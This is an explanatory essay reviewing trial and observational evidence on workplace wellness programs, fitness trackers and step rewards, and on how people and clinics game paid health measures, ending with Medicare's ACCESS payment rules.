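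The adjusted saving of $104 lies outside the 99 percent margin of error of the randomized estimate, but the comparison is less conclusive than this suggests because the $104 has a margin of error about as wide. The race results are more convincing, since both estimates are fairly precise and they clearly disagree.

### Earlier estimates of the return on investment

Employers had good reason to expect savings from wellness programs. In 2010, the economists Katherine Baicker, David Cutler and Zirui Song pooled earlier studies and calculated that for every dollar a company spent on wellness, medical costs fell by $3.27 and absence costs by $2.73.

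The first year of iThrive cost $152 for each person in the treatment group, excluding paid time off and fixed costs. The largest savings within Jones and colleagues' 99 percent margin of error were $396 per person in medical costs and $91 in absence, or $2.61 and $0.60 per dollar spent, both below the 2010 figures. Their central estimates were slight increases in both medical spending and absence, so the best guess is that the university would have lost money.

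The researchers also collected 112 earlier estimates of how wellness programs affect medical spending or absence, and reported that their own results ruled out 94 of them, or 84 percent. An earlier estimate counted as ruled out if it fell outside their confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with their data. For spending, they first capped the top 1 percent of bills so that a few very ill people wouldn't dominate the average. The estimated effect was then an increase of $17 a month, with a 95 percent interval from a decrease of about $21 to an increase of about $55. A $21 decrease is roughly 4 percent of average spending, so an earlier estimate of 10 percent savings across all eligible employees would be ruled out.

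An estimate ruled out in this sense can still be right for the company it came from, because the program or the workers there may have been different. The count also leaves out the earlier estimates' margins of error, many of which were probably wide.

Selection can't explain every disagreement with the earlier work, because the Illinois results also ruled out 21 of 22 estimates from earlier randomized trials. Selective publication may explain some of these disagreements. Among earlier studies that reported their margins of error, those without a significant result seemed only a third as likely to be published as those that found significant savings.

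### BJ's Wholesale Club

Song and Baicker, two of the three economists behind the optimistic 2010 estimate, ran the other large trial at a chain of warehouse stores, whose workforce was very different from a university's. In Harvard Medical School's *Do Wellness Programs Work*, Baicker notes that companies that choose to have a program may already employ more health-conscious people than companies that don't, so comparing companies can mislead in the same way as comparing workers.

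The researchers randomized whole worksites instead of individuals. If a few people in a store start walking at lunch, their colleagues may join them, and comparing whole stores captures that benefit too. In Illinois, participants could have influenced coworkers in the control group, which would have hidden an effect, although only 3 percent of that group said they had ever discussed iThrive with coworkers.

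*Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (2019) reports the 18-month results of a trial in which dietitians taught eight modules on nutrition, exercise, stress and related topics at 20 randomly chosen worksites with 4,037 employees. Another 140 worksites, with 28,937 employees, had no program. J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs on health* reports a participation rate of 35 percent. Participants in this trial were more often women, nonwhite and full-time salaried workers, so the kinds of people who join wellness programs vary from place to place.

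The researchers tested 80 outcomes and found significant improvements in two, both self-reported. At the program sites, 69.8 percent of employees said they exercised regularly, compared with 61.9 percent at control sites, and 69.2 percent said they were actively managing their weight, compared with 54.7 percent. The researchers found no significant improvement in body mass index, blood pressure, cholesterol, absence, job tenure, job performance, or any of 38 measures of medical spending and use.

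Employees at BJ's sites with the program were 14 percentage points more likely to say they were managing their weight, but their weight did not detectably differ. Their efforts may have been too small to produce a measurable change, or nutrition classes may have taught them which answer sounded right. The BJ's trial can't distinguish between these explanations. The Illinois researchers used gym entry records and race results, which don't depend on memory or a wish to please, and found no change in either, though people can exercise elsewhere. The BJ's surveys and screenings also reached fewer than half of the employees at the sites where researchers ran them, whereas the spending and employment results came from administrative records.

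By the third year, 25 worksites had the program and 135 did not. BenefitsPRO's *Wellness program study shows mixed findings after three years* (2021) states that more employees at the program sites reported healthy behavior, but health measures, medical and drug spending, absence and performance did not improve significantly. MedCity News adds that the program did not significantly affect whether employees stayed with the company.

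### Objections to the trials

When the 18-month results came out, MinnPost suggested that the follow-up might have been too short. The three-year results and the 30 months of spending data from Illinois partly address this concern. Heart disease takes longer than that to develop, so neither trial can exclude a benefit twenty years later. But such a benefit would presumably have to begin with a change in exercise, weight or blood pressure, and the trials tested for those changes and found none. An employer might not gain from a late benefit, since a fifth of the people in the Illinois study had left their jobs within 30 months.

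MinnPost also raised the possibility that employees needed larger payments. The Illinois study tested this with payments of up to $200 for the screening. The extra money brought in few extra people, and Jones and colleagues (2018) found no meaningful difference between the payment groups in the program's effect on medical spending. Both sets of payments rewarded attendance, however, so paying for the behavior itself, such as daily steps, needs separate trials.

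Another reply is that the programs were too generic. *Placing Workplace Wellness in Proper Context*, which appeared before either trial, notes that some surveys count a company as having a wellness program if it offers nothing but flu shots. Under a stricter federal definition, which also requires a supportive workplace environment and links to related services, only 6.9 percent of US companies had a comprehensive program in 2004. iThrive offered far more than flu shots. Its designers included all the main components wellness experts recommended, along with paid time off, and got more people to take part than most employers do. A program that also changed the food, working hours or workload might achieve more, but the trials tested roughly what employers buy.

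The case for targeting people who are already ill is stronger, because they have more to gain and cost more to treat. Miller (2021), in *Study Stokes Fresh Scrutiny of Wellness Programs' Value*, reports that other research suggests lasting improvements when programs help people manage chronic conditions. The two trials provide little evidence on this, since they tested programs open to everyone. Reif and colleagues found no significant differences in effect by race, job type or salary, but that doesn't show whether effects differ by disease.

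Much of the evidence for targeted programs still comes from studies without random assignment, however. *The Financial Impact of an Employee Wellness Program* (Boyce, DeVoe and colleagues, 2024) estimates the return on a University of Rochester program that aims to reduce the risk of heart disease. It builds on an earlier finding that nearly half of enrolled employees with moderate or high risk did better than initially predicted. These employees had chosen to enroll, and regression to the mean could explain some of their improvement, as it did in the Camden program.

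Other recent publications don't settle the matter either. *Outcomes Associated with Participation in the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study* (Payne, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses the Illinois data to compare employees under 50 with older ones. This may show who joins and why, but it is not a new trial. *Improvements in body composition, functional capacity, and cardiovascular fitness*, published in March 2026, reports that health workers in the United Arab Emirates lost weight and became fitter in a 90-day program. The program had no control group, and the paper calls for randomized trials to confirm the result.

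Finally, employees may like these programs. Nearly half of the Illinois employees who were offered no money for the screening went anyway, which suggests they saw some value in it or in the activities that followed. If they valued the program highly, they would probably be happier at work or less inclined to leave, but Jones and colleagues found no significant effect on job satisfaction. The improved opinion of management faded in the second year, and after 30 months the share who had left differed by only 0.2 percentage points between the groups. An employer can still reasonably offer a wellness program as a perk, but shouldn't expect it to pay for itself through lower medical bills.

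### How a program can make money without improving health

A program that improves nobody's health can still be profitable if it attracts people who are cheap to insure. Suppose two insurers each cover 500 active people, who cost $4,000 a year, and 500 inactive people, who cost $6,000. Each insurer charges everyone the same premium and pays $5 million a year in medical bills. After one insurer adds a free gym membership, it gains 200 active customers from its rival and loses 200 inactive customers to it. Its medical bills fall to $4.6 million and its rival's rise to $5.4 million, so the total is still $10 million. If the membership costs $100 for each of its 700 active customers, the first insurer is $330,000 better off.

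An employer that pays for its workers' health care can gain if a wellness program raises the share of employees who resemble its participants, and Jones and colleagues estimated how large that increase would have to be. In the year after the program began, participants cost $1,658 less than non-participants, and the program cost $271 per participant. About 22 percent of all eligible employees would take part (39 percent enrolled in the study, and 56 percent of the treatment group completed the first stage), so the program would cost an average of about $59 per eligible employee. Replacing one non-participant with someone like a participant saves $1,658 − $271 = $1,387. The program therefore pays for itself if it raises the share of participant-like employees by 59 / 1,387, or 4.3 percentage points, which is 43 people in a workforce of 1,000.

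The researchers found no sign that this happened through retention, since the program didn't affect who left. It could still happen through recruitment, if healthy applicants prefer employers with wellness programs, but the researchers followed existing employees and couldn't test that. The calculation also counts only medical costs. Participants had taken slightly more sick leave than non-participants before the program began, which would offset some of the gain.

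An employer can also use wellness incentives to shift costs among its current workers. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 lets companies offer incentives worth up to 30 percent of the cost of health coverage, or more than $5,600 for an average family plan in 2017. Suppose a company raises everyone's premium by $500 and refunds it to those who complete a screening. If 56 out of 100 employees do so, as in Illinois, the other 44 pay a total of $22,000 extra. In Illinois, employees who skipped the screening had higher medical bills on average and were more likely to be among the lowest paid.

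## Fitness trackers and payments for walking

The Illinois study paid employees to attend a screening or finish a class. With a tracker, an employer or insurer can pay people for walking and check their steps every day. Three large randomized trials have tested trackers and rewards. IDEA gave trackers to young adults on a weight-loss program, TRIPPA paid office workers in Singapore for their steps, and BE ACTIVE used games and money to get older Americans at risk of heart disease to walk more. Rewards increased walking in TRIPPA and BE ACTIVE. IDEA and TRIPPA found no improvement in health, and BE ACTIVE did not measure health outcomes.

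### A tracker added to a weight-loss program

In *Effect of Wearable Technology Combined With a Lifestyle Intervention* (2016), Jakicic, Davis and colleagues tested whether a tracker helps people keep off the weight they lose. They recruited 471 overweight or obese adults aged 18 to 35 at the University of Pittsburgh. For six months everyone followed the same program: a diet of 1,200 to 1,800 calories a day, an exercise target that rose from 100 to 300 minutes a week, weekly group sessions and a diary. After that, the group sessions became monthly, and staff added phone calls and text messages.

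The two groups differed only from that point on. One group typed its food and exercise into a study website. The other got a commercial tracker, worn on the upper arm, that displayed activity and calories burned. This group logged its food on the manufacturer's website.

The researchers designed the trial to detect an extra loss of 2.3 kg in the tracker group, but after two years that group had lost 2.4 kg less than the website group (3.5 kg compared with 5.9 kg). Part of this gap existed at six months, before anyone had a tracker, when the tracker group had lost 8.0 kg and the website group 8.6 kg. Over the next 18 months the tracker group regained 4.5 kg and the website group 2.7 kg.

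Nobody has explained the result. The tracker group reported cutting more calories than the other group (544 a day against 374), which doesn't support the idea that people rewarded themselves with food after seeing a good activity figure. Self-reported diets are unreliable, however, so the idea can't be ruled out. Measured activity did not differ significantly between the groups. *Guideline-Based Digital Exercise Interventions for Reducing Body Weight and Fat*, a 2025 review, notes that body mass index and body fat did not differ significantly either.

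Many participants hardly used the tracker. Of the 237 people in that group, 191 wore it for at least a day. Half of those wore it on 170 days or fewer out of roughly 550, and on a typical day they wore it for about four hours. The website group had to enter its exercise by hand, which may have kept people's attention on what they were doing. If so, the tracker group did worse more because it lost that habit than because of the tracker itself. IDEA can't settle this because it had no group without self-monitoring. It also lacked a final weight for a quarter of participants, although the gap between the groups was still 2.0 kg when the researchers filled in the missing weights with estimates.

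### Cash and charity in Singapore

IDEA did not pay participants for being active. *Effectiveness of activity trackers with and without incentives to increase physical activity* (Finkelstein, Haaland and colleagues, 2016) added payments. (The lead author is Eric Finkelstein, not the economist who ran the Camden trial.) The researchers assigned 800 full-time employees, mostly with desk jobs, to four groups. One got no tracker, one got a Fitbit, one got a Fitbit and raised money for a charity by walking, and one got a Fitbit and kept the money they earned by walking. The rewards ran for six months, and the researchers followed everyone for another six.

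Participants earned S$15 for a week with 50,000 to 70,000 steps and S$30 for a week with 70,000 or more. Only the first 20,000 steps in a day counted, to prevent injuries, and participants signed an oath that the steps were their own. The researchers measured the results with sealed activity monitors rather than the Fitbits. Everyone wore a monitor for a week at the start, at six months and at twelve months. The main outcome was minutes of moderate or vigorous activity in stretches of at least ten minutes, because such activity is more likely than casual movement to improve health.

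| Difference from the group without a tracker | Steps a day, 6 months | Steps a day, 12 months | Active minutes a week, 6 months | Active minutes a week, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker only | 340 more (not significant) | 450 more (not significant) | 16 more (not significant) | 37 more |
| Tracker and charity | 180 more (not significant) | 400 more (not significant) | 21 more | 32 more |
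| Tracker and cash | 1,050 more | 500 more | 29 more | 15 more (not significant) |

Cash payments increased walking while they lasted, but they were expensive. The cash group averaged 8,300 steps a day before the trial, or about 58,000 a week, so a typical participant could earn S$15 a week without walking more. Participants in this group earned S$620 on average. At six months they took 700 more steps a day than the tracker-only group. If that difference held for all 26 weeks, each extra 1,000 steps cost about S$5.

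Among people wearing Fitbits during the reward period, the cash group logged 11,010 steps a day and the tracker-only group 8,550. That difference of 2,460 is much larger than the 700 the sealed monitors measured. The two figures cover different weeks and somewhat different people, but the most likely reason for most of the gap is that people paid by the step wear the tracker for more of the day. An employer looking only at its own dashboard would have overestimated the effect of the money by a factor of about three.

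None of the groups significantly improved in weight, blood pressure, estimated fitness or quality of life compared with the group that had no tracker. There is some doubt about blood pressure, because at six months systolic pressure in the tracker-only group was 3.8 mm Hg lower than in the group without trackers, with a margin of error from 8.1 lower to 0.5 higher. By twelve months the difference was 0.1, though that estimate was no more precise. The participants were also young, at 35 on average, and only 9 percent had high blood pressure at the start. But Finkelstein and colleagues had judged in advance that fewer than 30 extra active minutes a week were unlikely to improve health noticeably, and at six months even the cash group fell just short of 30.

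### After the payments stopped

When the rewards ended, the share of the cash group wearing the tracker fell from 88 percent to about 10 percent. At twelve months, this group did 23 fewer active minutes a week than people who had received a tracker without rewards. Psychologists have long suspected that paying people to do something can displace their own reasons for doing it, so that they do less of it once the payments stop.

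TRIPPA is consistent with that idea but doesn't prove it. At twelve months, the cash group took almost the same number of steps as the tracker-only group, and still took 500 more a day than people who never had a tracker. The 23 minutes also come from one of many comparisons, some of which would show a difference by chance.

The tracker-only group had its largest advantage at twelve months, even though nine in ten participants had stopped wearing the device by then. The group improved by 16 minutes, but much of the 37-minute difference arose because people without a tracker became less active. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that people may have worn the tracker long enough to learn how active they were and then no longer needed it. That's possible, and it would mean that abandoning a tracker isn't always a failure, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one trial in which the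 step counts did not differ significantly.

### Games and money for people at risk of heart disease

The Singapore trial paid everyone for reaching the same step totals, however much they already walked. *Effect of gamification, financial incentives, or both to increase physical activity* (Fanaroff, Patel and colleagues, 2024) reports the BE ACTIVE trial, which set each person's goal relative to their own starting point. Researchers searched health records for patients who had heart or vascular disease or a raised risk of it. Participants were 67 years old on average and walked about 5,000 steps a day. After a two-week baseline period, they chose a daily goal 33 to 50 percent higher, which was roughly 1,900 extra steps.

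The lead author explains the rewards in a lecture, *Rigorous Testing of Behavior Change Interventions* (Fanaroff, 2024). In the game group, participants received 70 points at the start of each week and lost 10 for every day they missed their goal. Their weekly total moved them up or down through levels from blue to platinum, and a friend or relative got a weekly email about their progress. In the payment group, participants received $14 a week and lost $2 for each missed day. Both schemes gave the reward first and then deducted from it because people tend to work harder to avoid a loss than to earn an equal gain. A third group had both the game and the money. The control group also had a Fitbit, a goal and a daily text message about whether they had met it, so the trial tested the effect of adding rewards to a tracker, not the effect of the tracker itself.

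| Group | Change in daily steps during the year | Gain over control during the year | Gain over control in the six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,418 more | | |
| Game | 1,954 more | 538 | 460 (not significant) |
| Money | 1,915 more | 492 | 328 (not significant) |
| Game and money | 2,297 more | 868 | 576 |

Every group walked more, including the control group. The tracker, the goal and the daily message may have caused some of the increase. Regression to the mean probably contributed too, because the trial excluded anyone who averaged more than 7,500 steps a day during the two-week baseline period, and some of the remaining participants must have been walking less than usual in those weeks. Without a control group, the game would have seemed to add 1,954 steps a day, more than three times the 538 it added beyond the effect of a tracker and text messages.

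Fanaroff uses observational data to project that 1,700 more steps a day would add about 1.2 years of life, and 500 more about 0.4 years. The 1,700-step figure compares participants with their own baseline, so it includes the effect of whatever raised the control group's steps. The 500-step figure compares the game with the control group, so it gives a fairer estimate of what the game itself might achieve if the association were causal and people kept walking.

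The BE ACTIVE results can't be used to check either projection, because "we did not collect data on participants' health outcomes in this trial," as Fanaroff told the cardiology magazine DAIC (2024). Only participants who had both the game and the money increased their moderate or vigorous activity significantly more than the control group did. The difference was 26 minutes a week during the program and 13 minutes afterward, which was no longer statistically significant. Fanaroff says in the lecture that large trials need to show better health before insurers and others will pay for such a program.

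The game would be fairly cheap to run, at about $450 a person for the tracker, software and staff time, and payments would add about $400. Adding money to the game increased walking by about 330 steps a day, and only that combination had a significant gain afterwards. Fanaroff describes the extra cost as bringing no incremental benefit, but that is fair only if one compares money alone with the game alone.

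In the first phase of recruitment, the researchers contacted more than 58,000 patients and randomized fewer than 2 percent of them. Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups fair, but it doesn't make the volunteers typical of all patients. A health system that enrolled everyone at risk in the same game should expect a smaller effect.

### What pooled trials find

Older reviews are more favorable to trackers than these three trials. *A Scientific Overview of Smartphone Applications and Electronic Devices for Weight Management* (2019) cites a pooled analysis of randomized trials in which people with pedometers, the simple step counters that preceded today's trackers, took nearly 2,500 more steps a day than people without them. It also cites nine studies in which pedometer users lost an average of 1.27 kg without dieting, and a review that found small improvements in body mass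 index and blood pressure. If all these effects lasted for years, a cheap step counter would be one of the more cost-effective tools in preventive medicine.

There are reasons to doubt it. The 1.27 kg weight loss is measured from participants' own starting weight. The 2,500-step increase comes from a 2007 review, and Finkelstein and colleagues point out that most studies in it counted steps with the pedometer itself, so people who wore the device longer would seem to have walked more. The programs lasted only 18 weeks on average, weight loss was not correlated with the increase in steps, and regression to the mean may explain the fall in blood pressure. For phone apps that encourage activity, the 2019 overview reports a pooled gain of 477 steps a day, which was not statistically significant.

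*Effectiveness of Wearable Trackers on Physical Activity in Healthy Adults* (2020) pooled 12 randomized trials. Trackers raised activity by about 0.6 standard deviations in the seven trials that did not select people by weight, and by 0.2, which was not significant, in the five trials of overweight adults. This difference does not establish that trackers work less well for overweight people, because the margins of error overlap a great deal and results varied within each set of trials. Trackers had no significant effect on weight in the four trials that reported it. *Long-Term Weight Management Using Wearable Technology in Overweight and Obese Adults* (2020) similarly concludes from three studies that tracker users lost weight and became more active, but did no better than the comparison groups.

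The 2021 trial *Effect of Behaviorally Designed Gamification With Social Incentives on Lifestyle Modification* tested games in people with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes, who had more to gain than most. Here too, activity rose over a year compared with a control group, but the games made no significant difference to weight or HbA1c, which fell in every group, including the control group.

### Who keeps walking

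The extra steps seem to last longer when part of the program continues after the rewards end. In TRIPPA, where nothing continued, the cash group's gain over people without a tracker fell from 1,050 steps to 500 in six months. In BE ACTIVE, where participants kept receiving a daily text about their steps, the group with both rewards kept 576 of its 868 extra steps, and people were still recording data on about 70 percent of days in the last month. The participants and rewards also differed between the trials, so the texts may not be the reason more of the gain lasted in BE ACTIVE.

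*Effect of Gamification With and Without Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity* (2021) tested a game with and without money on 180 overweight veterans. Only the version with money raised steps significantly, and after the program its advantage fell to 564 steps a day and was no longer significant. In the diabetes trial, people who competed with one another stayed more active for the full year, while those whose game relied on support from a friend or relative became less active in the second half.

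One reason rewards might wear off is that a fixed goal rarely suits people. It is too easy for some, out of reach for others, and the same on a sick day as on a free Saturday. *Optimizing and Testing an Individualized and Adaptive Physical Activity Digital Health Intervention* (Kim, Mansour-Assi and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of YourMove, a 12-month trial of adaptive goals. The trial enrolled 386 inactive adults aged 25 to 80. All received a Fitbit, weekly text messages and up to $50 for meeting step goals, but the control group's goal and points stayed the same throughout.

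For the other group, the software first runs an experiment on each person to learn how their step count changes with different goals and rewards, and with factors such as stress, busyness and the weather. It builds a personal model from the results. Each day the software uses the model to predict how the person will respond to different goals and numbers of points, and chooses a combination meant to move them toward a steady level of around 7,500 or 8,000 steps. It then compares the prediction with what the person did and adjusts the model. If someone stops responding to goals, for example, it can offer more points. Participants also use a separate tool to try an exercise strategy for a week and decide for themselves whether it helped.

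The main outcome is active minutes at 12 months, measured with a separate monitor, as in TRIPPA. The researchers also planned to measure fitness, body composition, quality of life, anxiety and depression, so the trial has health outcomes and guardrail measures that BE ACTIVE lacked. They expected results by early 2026. Both groups get a tracker and payments, so the comparison measures only the effect of personalizing them.

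### Steps and the risk of dying

Whether a few hundred extra steps are worth paying for depends on their effect on health, and most of the evidence on that is observational. *Daily steps and all-cause mortality* (2022) combined 15 cohorts with 47,471 adults, of whom 3,013 died over a median of about seven years. *Prospective Associations of Daily Step Counts and Intensity* (del Pozo Cruz, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2022) followed 78,500 people in the UK and found that those who walked more, up to about 10,000 steps a day, had lower death rates and less cancer and heart disease. According to *Dose‐response association between step count and cardiovascular disease risk markers*, a pooled analysis of ten cohorts found that mortality was 8.5 percent lower for every extra 1,000 daily steps, up to around 7,500.

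A 2025 analysis led by Melody Ding of the University of Sydney found a steeper relationship. People who took 7,000 steps a day had a 47 percent lower risk of death than people who took 2,000, or about 12 percent lower for each additional 1,000 steps.

Illness must account for some of these very large differences, since heart failure is not the only disease that keeps people from walking. Someone with undiagnosed cancer may feel tired for months and stay at home. Researchers adjust for known diseases and often leave out deaths in the first year or two of follow-up, when hidden illness would matter most. But they can't adjust for undiagnosed diseases, and a yes-or-no record of heart disease doesn't show how severe it is.

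Another error works in the opposite direction, making walking look less beneficial than it is. Cohort studies typically measure steps for about a week and then follow people for years. One week is a noisy measure of habits, so some habitual walkers end up in the low group and some sedentary people in the high group. Nobody knows which of the two errors is larger. The benefit per step is probably larger for people who walk least, as Fanaroff notes, which is an argument for spending money on them rather than on office workers who already take 8,000 steps a day.

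### Exercise trials that counted disability and deaths

Randomized trials of exercise avoid the problem of hidden illness, and a few have been large enough to measure health outcomes that matter to people. The LIFE trial in the United States assigned 1,635 inactive adults aged 70 to 89 to an exercise program or to health education classes. The program centered on walking and added strength, flexibility and balance training. Over an average of 2.6 years, 30.1 percent of the exercise group and 35.5 percent of the education group lost the ability to walk 400 meters, so the program prevented this loss for about one in every 19 participants. The death rate was no lower with exercise (5.9 percent, compared with 5.1 percent in the education group), and the difference was well within chance.

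Generation 100, a Norwegian trial, was designed to measure deaths. It assigned 1,567 people in their seventies to two sessions a week of moderate exercise, two sessions a week of intense exercise, or advice to follow the national guidelines. After five years, 5.9 percent of the moderate group, 3.0 percent of the intense group and 4.7 percent of the advice group had died. None of these differences was statistically significant. But the trial could have missed a real benefit, because the advice group was also quite active, so the groups' exercise differed only slightly, and there were only about 70 deaths in total.

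There is good trial evidence that exercise helps frail older people stay mobile, but neither study found clear evidence that it makes them live longer. Both trials tested larger increases in activity than the small step gains that trackers produce. LIFE's participants, for example, attended supervised sessions twice a week for years.

### What 200 extra steps a day might be worth

Suppose an app gets people who walk fewer than 7,500 steps a day to take 200 more. Mortality is 8.5 percent lower per 1,000 steps, so 200 steps correspond to 0.2 × 8.5 = 1.7 percent lower mortality. In the 15 cohorts, about 10 people per 1,000 died each year. Among 10,000 similar people, one would therefore expect about 1,010 deaths over ten years, and 1.7 percent lower mortality would mean 17 fewer deaths.

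That figure assumes that the whole association is causal and that people keep up the extra steps for ten years. If only half of the association is causal, the app prevents about 9 deaths. If the gain shrinks steadily to nothing over the first year, people average 100 extra steps for one year instead of 200 for ten, which is a twentieth of the walking.

| | Whole association causal | Half causal |
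|---|---|---|
| Gain lasts ten years | 17 deaths avoided | 9 |
| Gain fades to zero within a year | 0.9 | 0.4 |

In the last case, about 23,000 people would have to use the app to prevent one death. With the steeper slope from the 2025 analysis, every number in the table would be nearly 50% larger. The bottom row could be too low if a year of extra walking has some lasting benefit, or too high if the body takes more than a year to respond. The table counts only deaths, so it omits other outcomes such as mobility, which exercise protected in LIFE. Still, allowing for the effect to fade lowers the estimate far more than allowing for doubts about causation, so a program that keeps half its effect for a decade is worth much more than one that doubles its effect for six months.

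Testing the top left figure directly isn't feasible. A trial would have to record about 107,000 deaths to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1.7 percent reduction in deaths. At the cohorts' death rate, that would require following about two million people for five years.

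## How people, clinics and algorithms game a health measure

When a reward depends on a health measure, people can raise the measure in ways that do little for health. Suppose an insurer pays a customer $2 for each day her tracker records 10,000 steps. She could cheat by clipping the tracker to her dog. She could also start wearing it in the evenings as well as at work. Her count would rise without any extra walking, but this is harmless because she did take those steps. Or she might replace a weekly swim, which the tracker barely records, with a walk. The added steps would be real, but she may be no fitter because she has only switched to exercise that earns the reward. Clinics can respond to payment in the same ways, and algorithms can produce similar results without any intent.

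### Fake steps

Faking steps takes little skill or money. Boing Boing's *Cheap phone rocker for boosting your daily step count* (2019) describes gadgets sold on AliExpress for about $2 that rock a phone so that its pedometer counts steps. People have attached trackers to objects and animals to win office competitions, including hamster wheels, power tools, ceiling fans and dogs, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2016). A dog can log 13,000 to 30,000 steps a day. The artists Tega Brain and Surya Mattu, featured by CBS News, attached Fitbits to metronomes and bicycle wheels after learning that insurers offered discounts based on tracker data.

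The evidence that people use a device to fake step counts and cheat insurers is thin. Boing Boing's story rests on a tweet by the technology writer Matthew Brennan, who wrote that some Chinese insurers give discounts to people who consistently reach a set step count. Cult of Mac repeats the tweet and adds that there is no more information about the device. Oddity Central describes a second sighting, in a restaurant in Harbin, by a man who had heard that diners used the device to qualify for such discounts. Neither man described a customer who had actually received a discount this way.

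Sales of phone-swinging gadgets wouldn't show how many people use them to fake a health measure, because people also buy them for games. One buyer reports in a review on the shopping site Desertcart that leaving a phone swinging overnight for seven hours added 32.5 km in Pokémon Go.

Some schemes pay enough to tempt people to cheat. A reporter for Fortune (2016) tried the tracker from a UnitedHealthcare program that set goals for the number, frequency and intensity of steps. Five days of ordinary use would have earned $12.25, so a $2 gadget that fooled the tracker could have paid for itself within a day. The reporter easily reached 10,000 steps but never met the intensity goal, despite 20-minute sessions on an elliptical machine. An intensity goal may make it less profitable to fool the tracker with a slowly rocking device, but it also costs honest users money.

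There seems to be no good estimate of how many people cheat. The best-known experiment on the subject was published in PLOS ONE, according to Osborne Clarke. Refractor reports that Sohrab Saeb's team at Northwestern University asked 14 people to trick a phone's activity app, for example by shaking the phone while seated, and then used the motion data to retrain the app to recognize such tricks. The experiment shows that software can learn to detect some kinds of faking, but it didn't measure how often people fake activity unprompted.

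The Singapore trial of cash rewards gives a rough upper limit on cheating. The measured effect of the money was 1,760 steps a day higher on the Fitbits than on the sealed monitors, probably mostly because of longer Fitbit wear. Even if cheating explained the whole gap, it would account for only 16 percent of the steps that the cash group logged. But those participants had signed an oath, and an insurer's ordinary customers might cheat more.

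Without a good estimate of how many customers cheat, an insurer can't easily judge whether policing is worthwhile. Suppose 2 percent of 1,000 customers fake their steps, and detection software catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of honest customers. It would flag 18 cheats and 49 honest people. Some honest data does look odd. Carol Torgan's *Why it's Easy to Fool Your Activity Tracker* lists folding napkins, playing the drums and washing one's hands among the activities that trackers have counted as steps. Trackers can also undercount steps, which the American Medical Association warns could reduce the rewards of someone who did the walking.

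### The UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework

The evidence on clinics is much better, because the UK paid nearly all its family doctors for measured results and researchers could study their records. The payment scheme, called the Quality and Outcomes Framework, began in April 2004 and soon supplied about a quarter of a typical practice's income. One target was a blood pressure of 150/90 or lower in patients with high blood pressure. The payment rose with the share of patients who met each target, up to a ceiling.

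Doran, Fullwood and colleagues (2006), in *Pay-for-Performance Programs in Family Practices in the United Kingdom*, found that the typical English practice met the clinical targets for 83 percent of eligible patients in the scheme's first year. The scheme doesn't account for all of that, since care was already improving. Campbell, Reeves and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England*, followed 42 practices from 1998 to 2007. Improvement sped up for asthma and diabetes care just after the payments began, but not for heart disease care, and by 2007 it had slowed for all three.

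Meanwhile, in the same 42 practices, the quality of unpaid care declined for patients with asthma or heart disease, and patients became less likely to see the same doctor each time. A larger analysis, *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011), compared 23 paid activities with 19 unpaid ones in 148 practices. By the third year, doctors were performing the unpaid activities less often than earlier trends predicted, though the shortfall was small. Like the customer who gave up swimming, those doctors weren't cheating; they had limited time and spent more of it on what the government paid for.

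These comparisons depend on forecasts of what would have happened without the scheme, because the whole country adopted it at once, leaving no control group. Doctors may also have started recording paid activities more carefully, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

The scheme also let doctors exclude patients from a target, with good reason, because a practice would otherwise lose money if it didn't try to lower a dying patient's cholesterol. But excluding patients who miss the target also raises a practice's score. If 70 of a practice's 100 patients with high blood pressure meet the target, it scores 70 percent. If it excludes 10 of the 30 who don't, it scores 70 out of 90, or 78 percent, without treating anyone differently.

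Most practices used exclusions sparingly. Doran and colleagues found that the typical practice excluded 6 percent of patients in the first year, while about 1 percent of practices excluded more than 15 percent. Their *Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians* (2008) estimated that exclusions accounted for only about 1.5 percent of the scheme's cost. Doctors excluded patients more often from targets for treatment and test results than from targets for routine checks. We would expect this pattern whether doctors were gaming the score or using clinical judgment, so totals like these can't separate the two. Clinical judgment would produce it because a frail patient can usually have a blood pressure check even when more drugs would be unwise.

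It is also unclear whether the scheme saved lives. *Long-term evidence for the effect of pay-for-performance in primary care on mortality in the UK* (Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues, 2016) compared UK deaths from the targeted diseases with those in a weighted combination of other rich countries. It estimated about 4 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people, with a margin of error from 8 fewer to 1 more.

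### Medicare's ACCESS model

Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, has started paying for measured results from companies that treat patients through apps, connected devices and AI. Its ten-year ACCESS model began on July 5, 2026. *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the rules through the end of 2027. Two of the model's four tracks cover heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, one covers chronic pain, and one covers depression and anxiety. In the track for people who already have diabetes, kidney disease or arterial disease, a patient can meet each target by reaching a fixed level or by improving enough.

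| Measure | Fixed level | Or improvement over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | Below 130 mm Hg | 15 mm Hg lower |
| Weight | Body mass index below 30, with no more than 5% weight gain | 5% lower |
| HbA1c, for people with diabetes | Below 7.5% | 1 percentage point lower |
| LDL cholesterol, for people with abnormal blood fats or arterial disease | Below 100 mg/dL, or 70 with arterial disease | 30 mg/dL lower |

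The target levels are fairly moderate. The HbA1c target matches the level that the standard group reached in ACCORD, where more intensive treatment led to more deaths. For pain, depression and anxiety, the model uses questionnaires about symptoms and daily functioning. These are closer to health outcomes than a blood test, but they may be easier to influence because the company that collects the answers gets paid for them.

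A company can receive up to $420 for a patient's first year in this track, of which Medicare pays 80 percent, or $336. Medicare pays half of its share in monthly installments and withholds the rest until it knows the results. The company earns the full amount if at least half of its patients meet every target that applies to them. For 100 patients, the full amount from Medicare is $33,600. The company would get 80 percent of that if 40 patients met all their targets, and half if 25 or fewer did. Each success from the 26th to the 50th therefore adds $672, and successes after the 50th add nothing.

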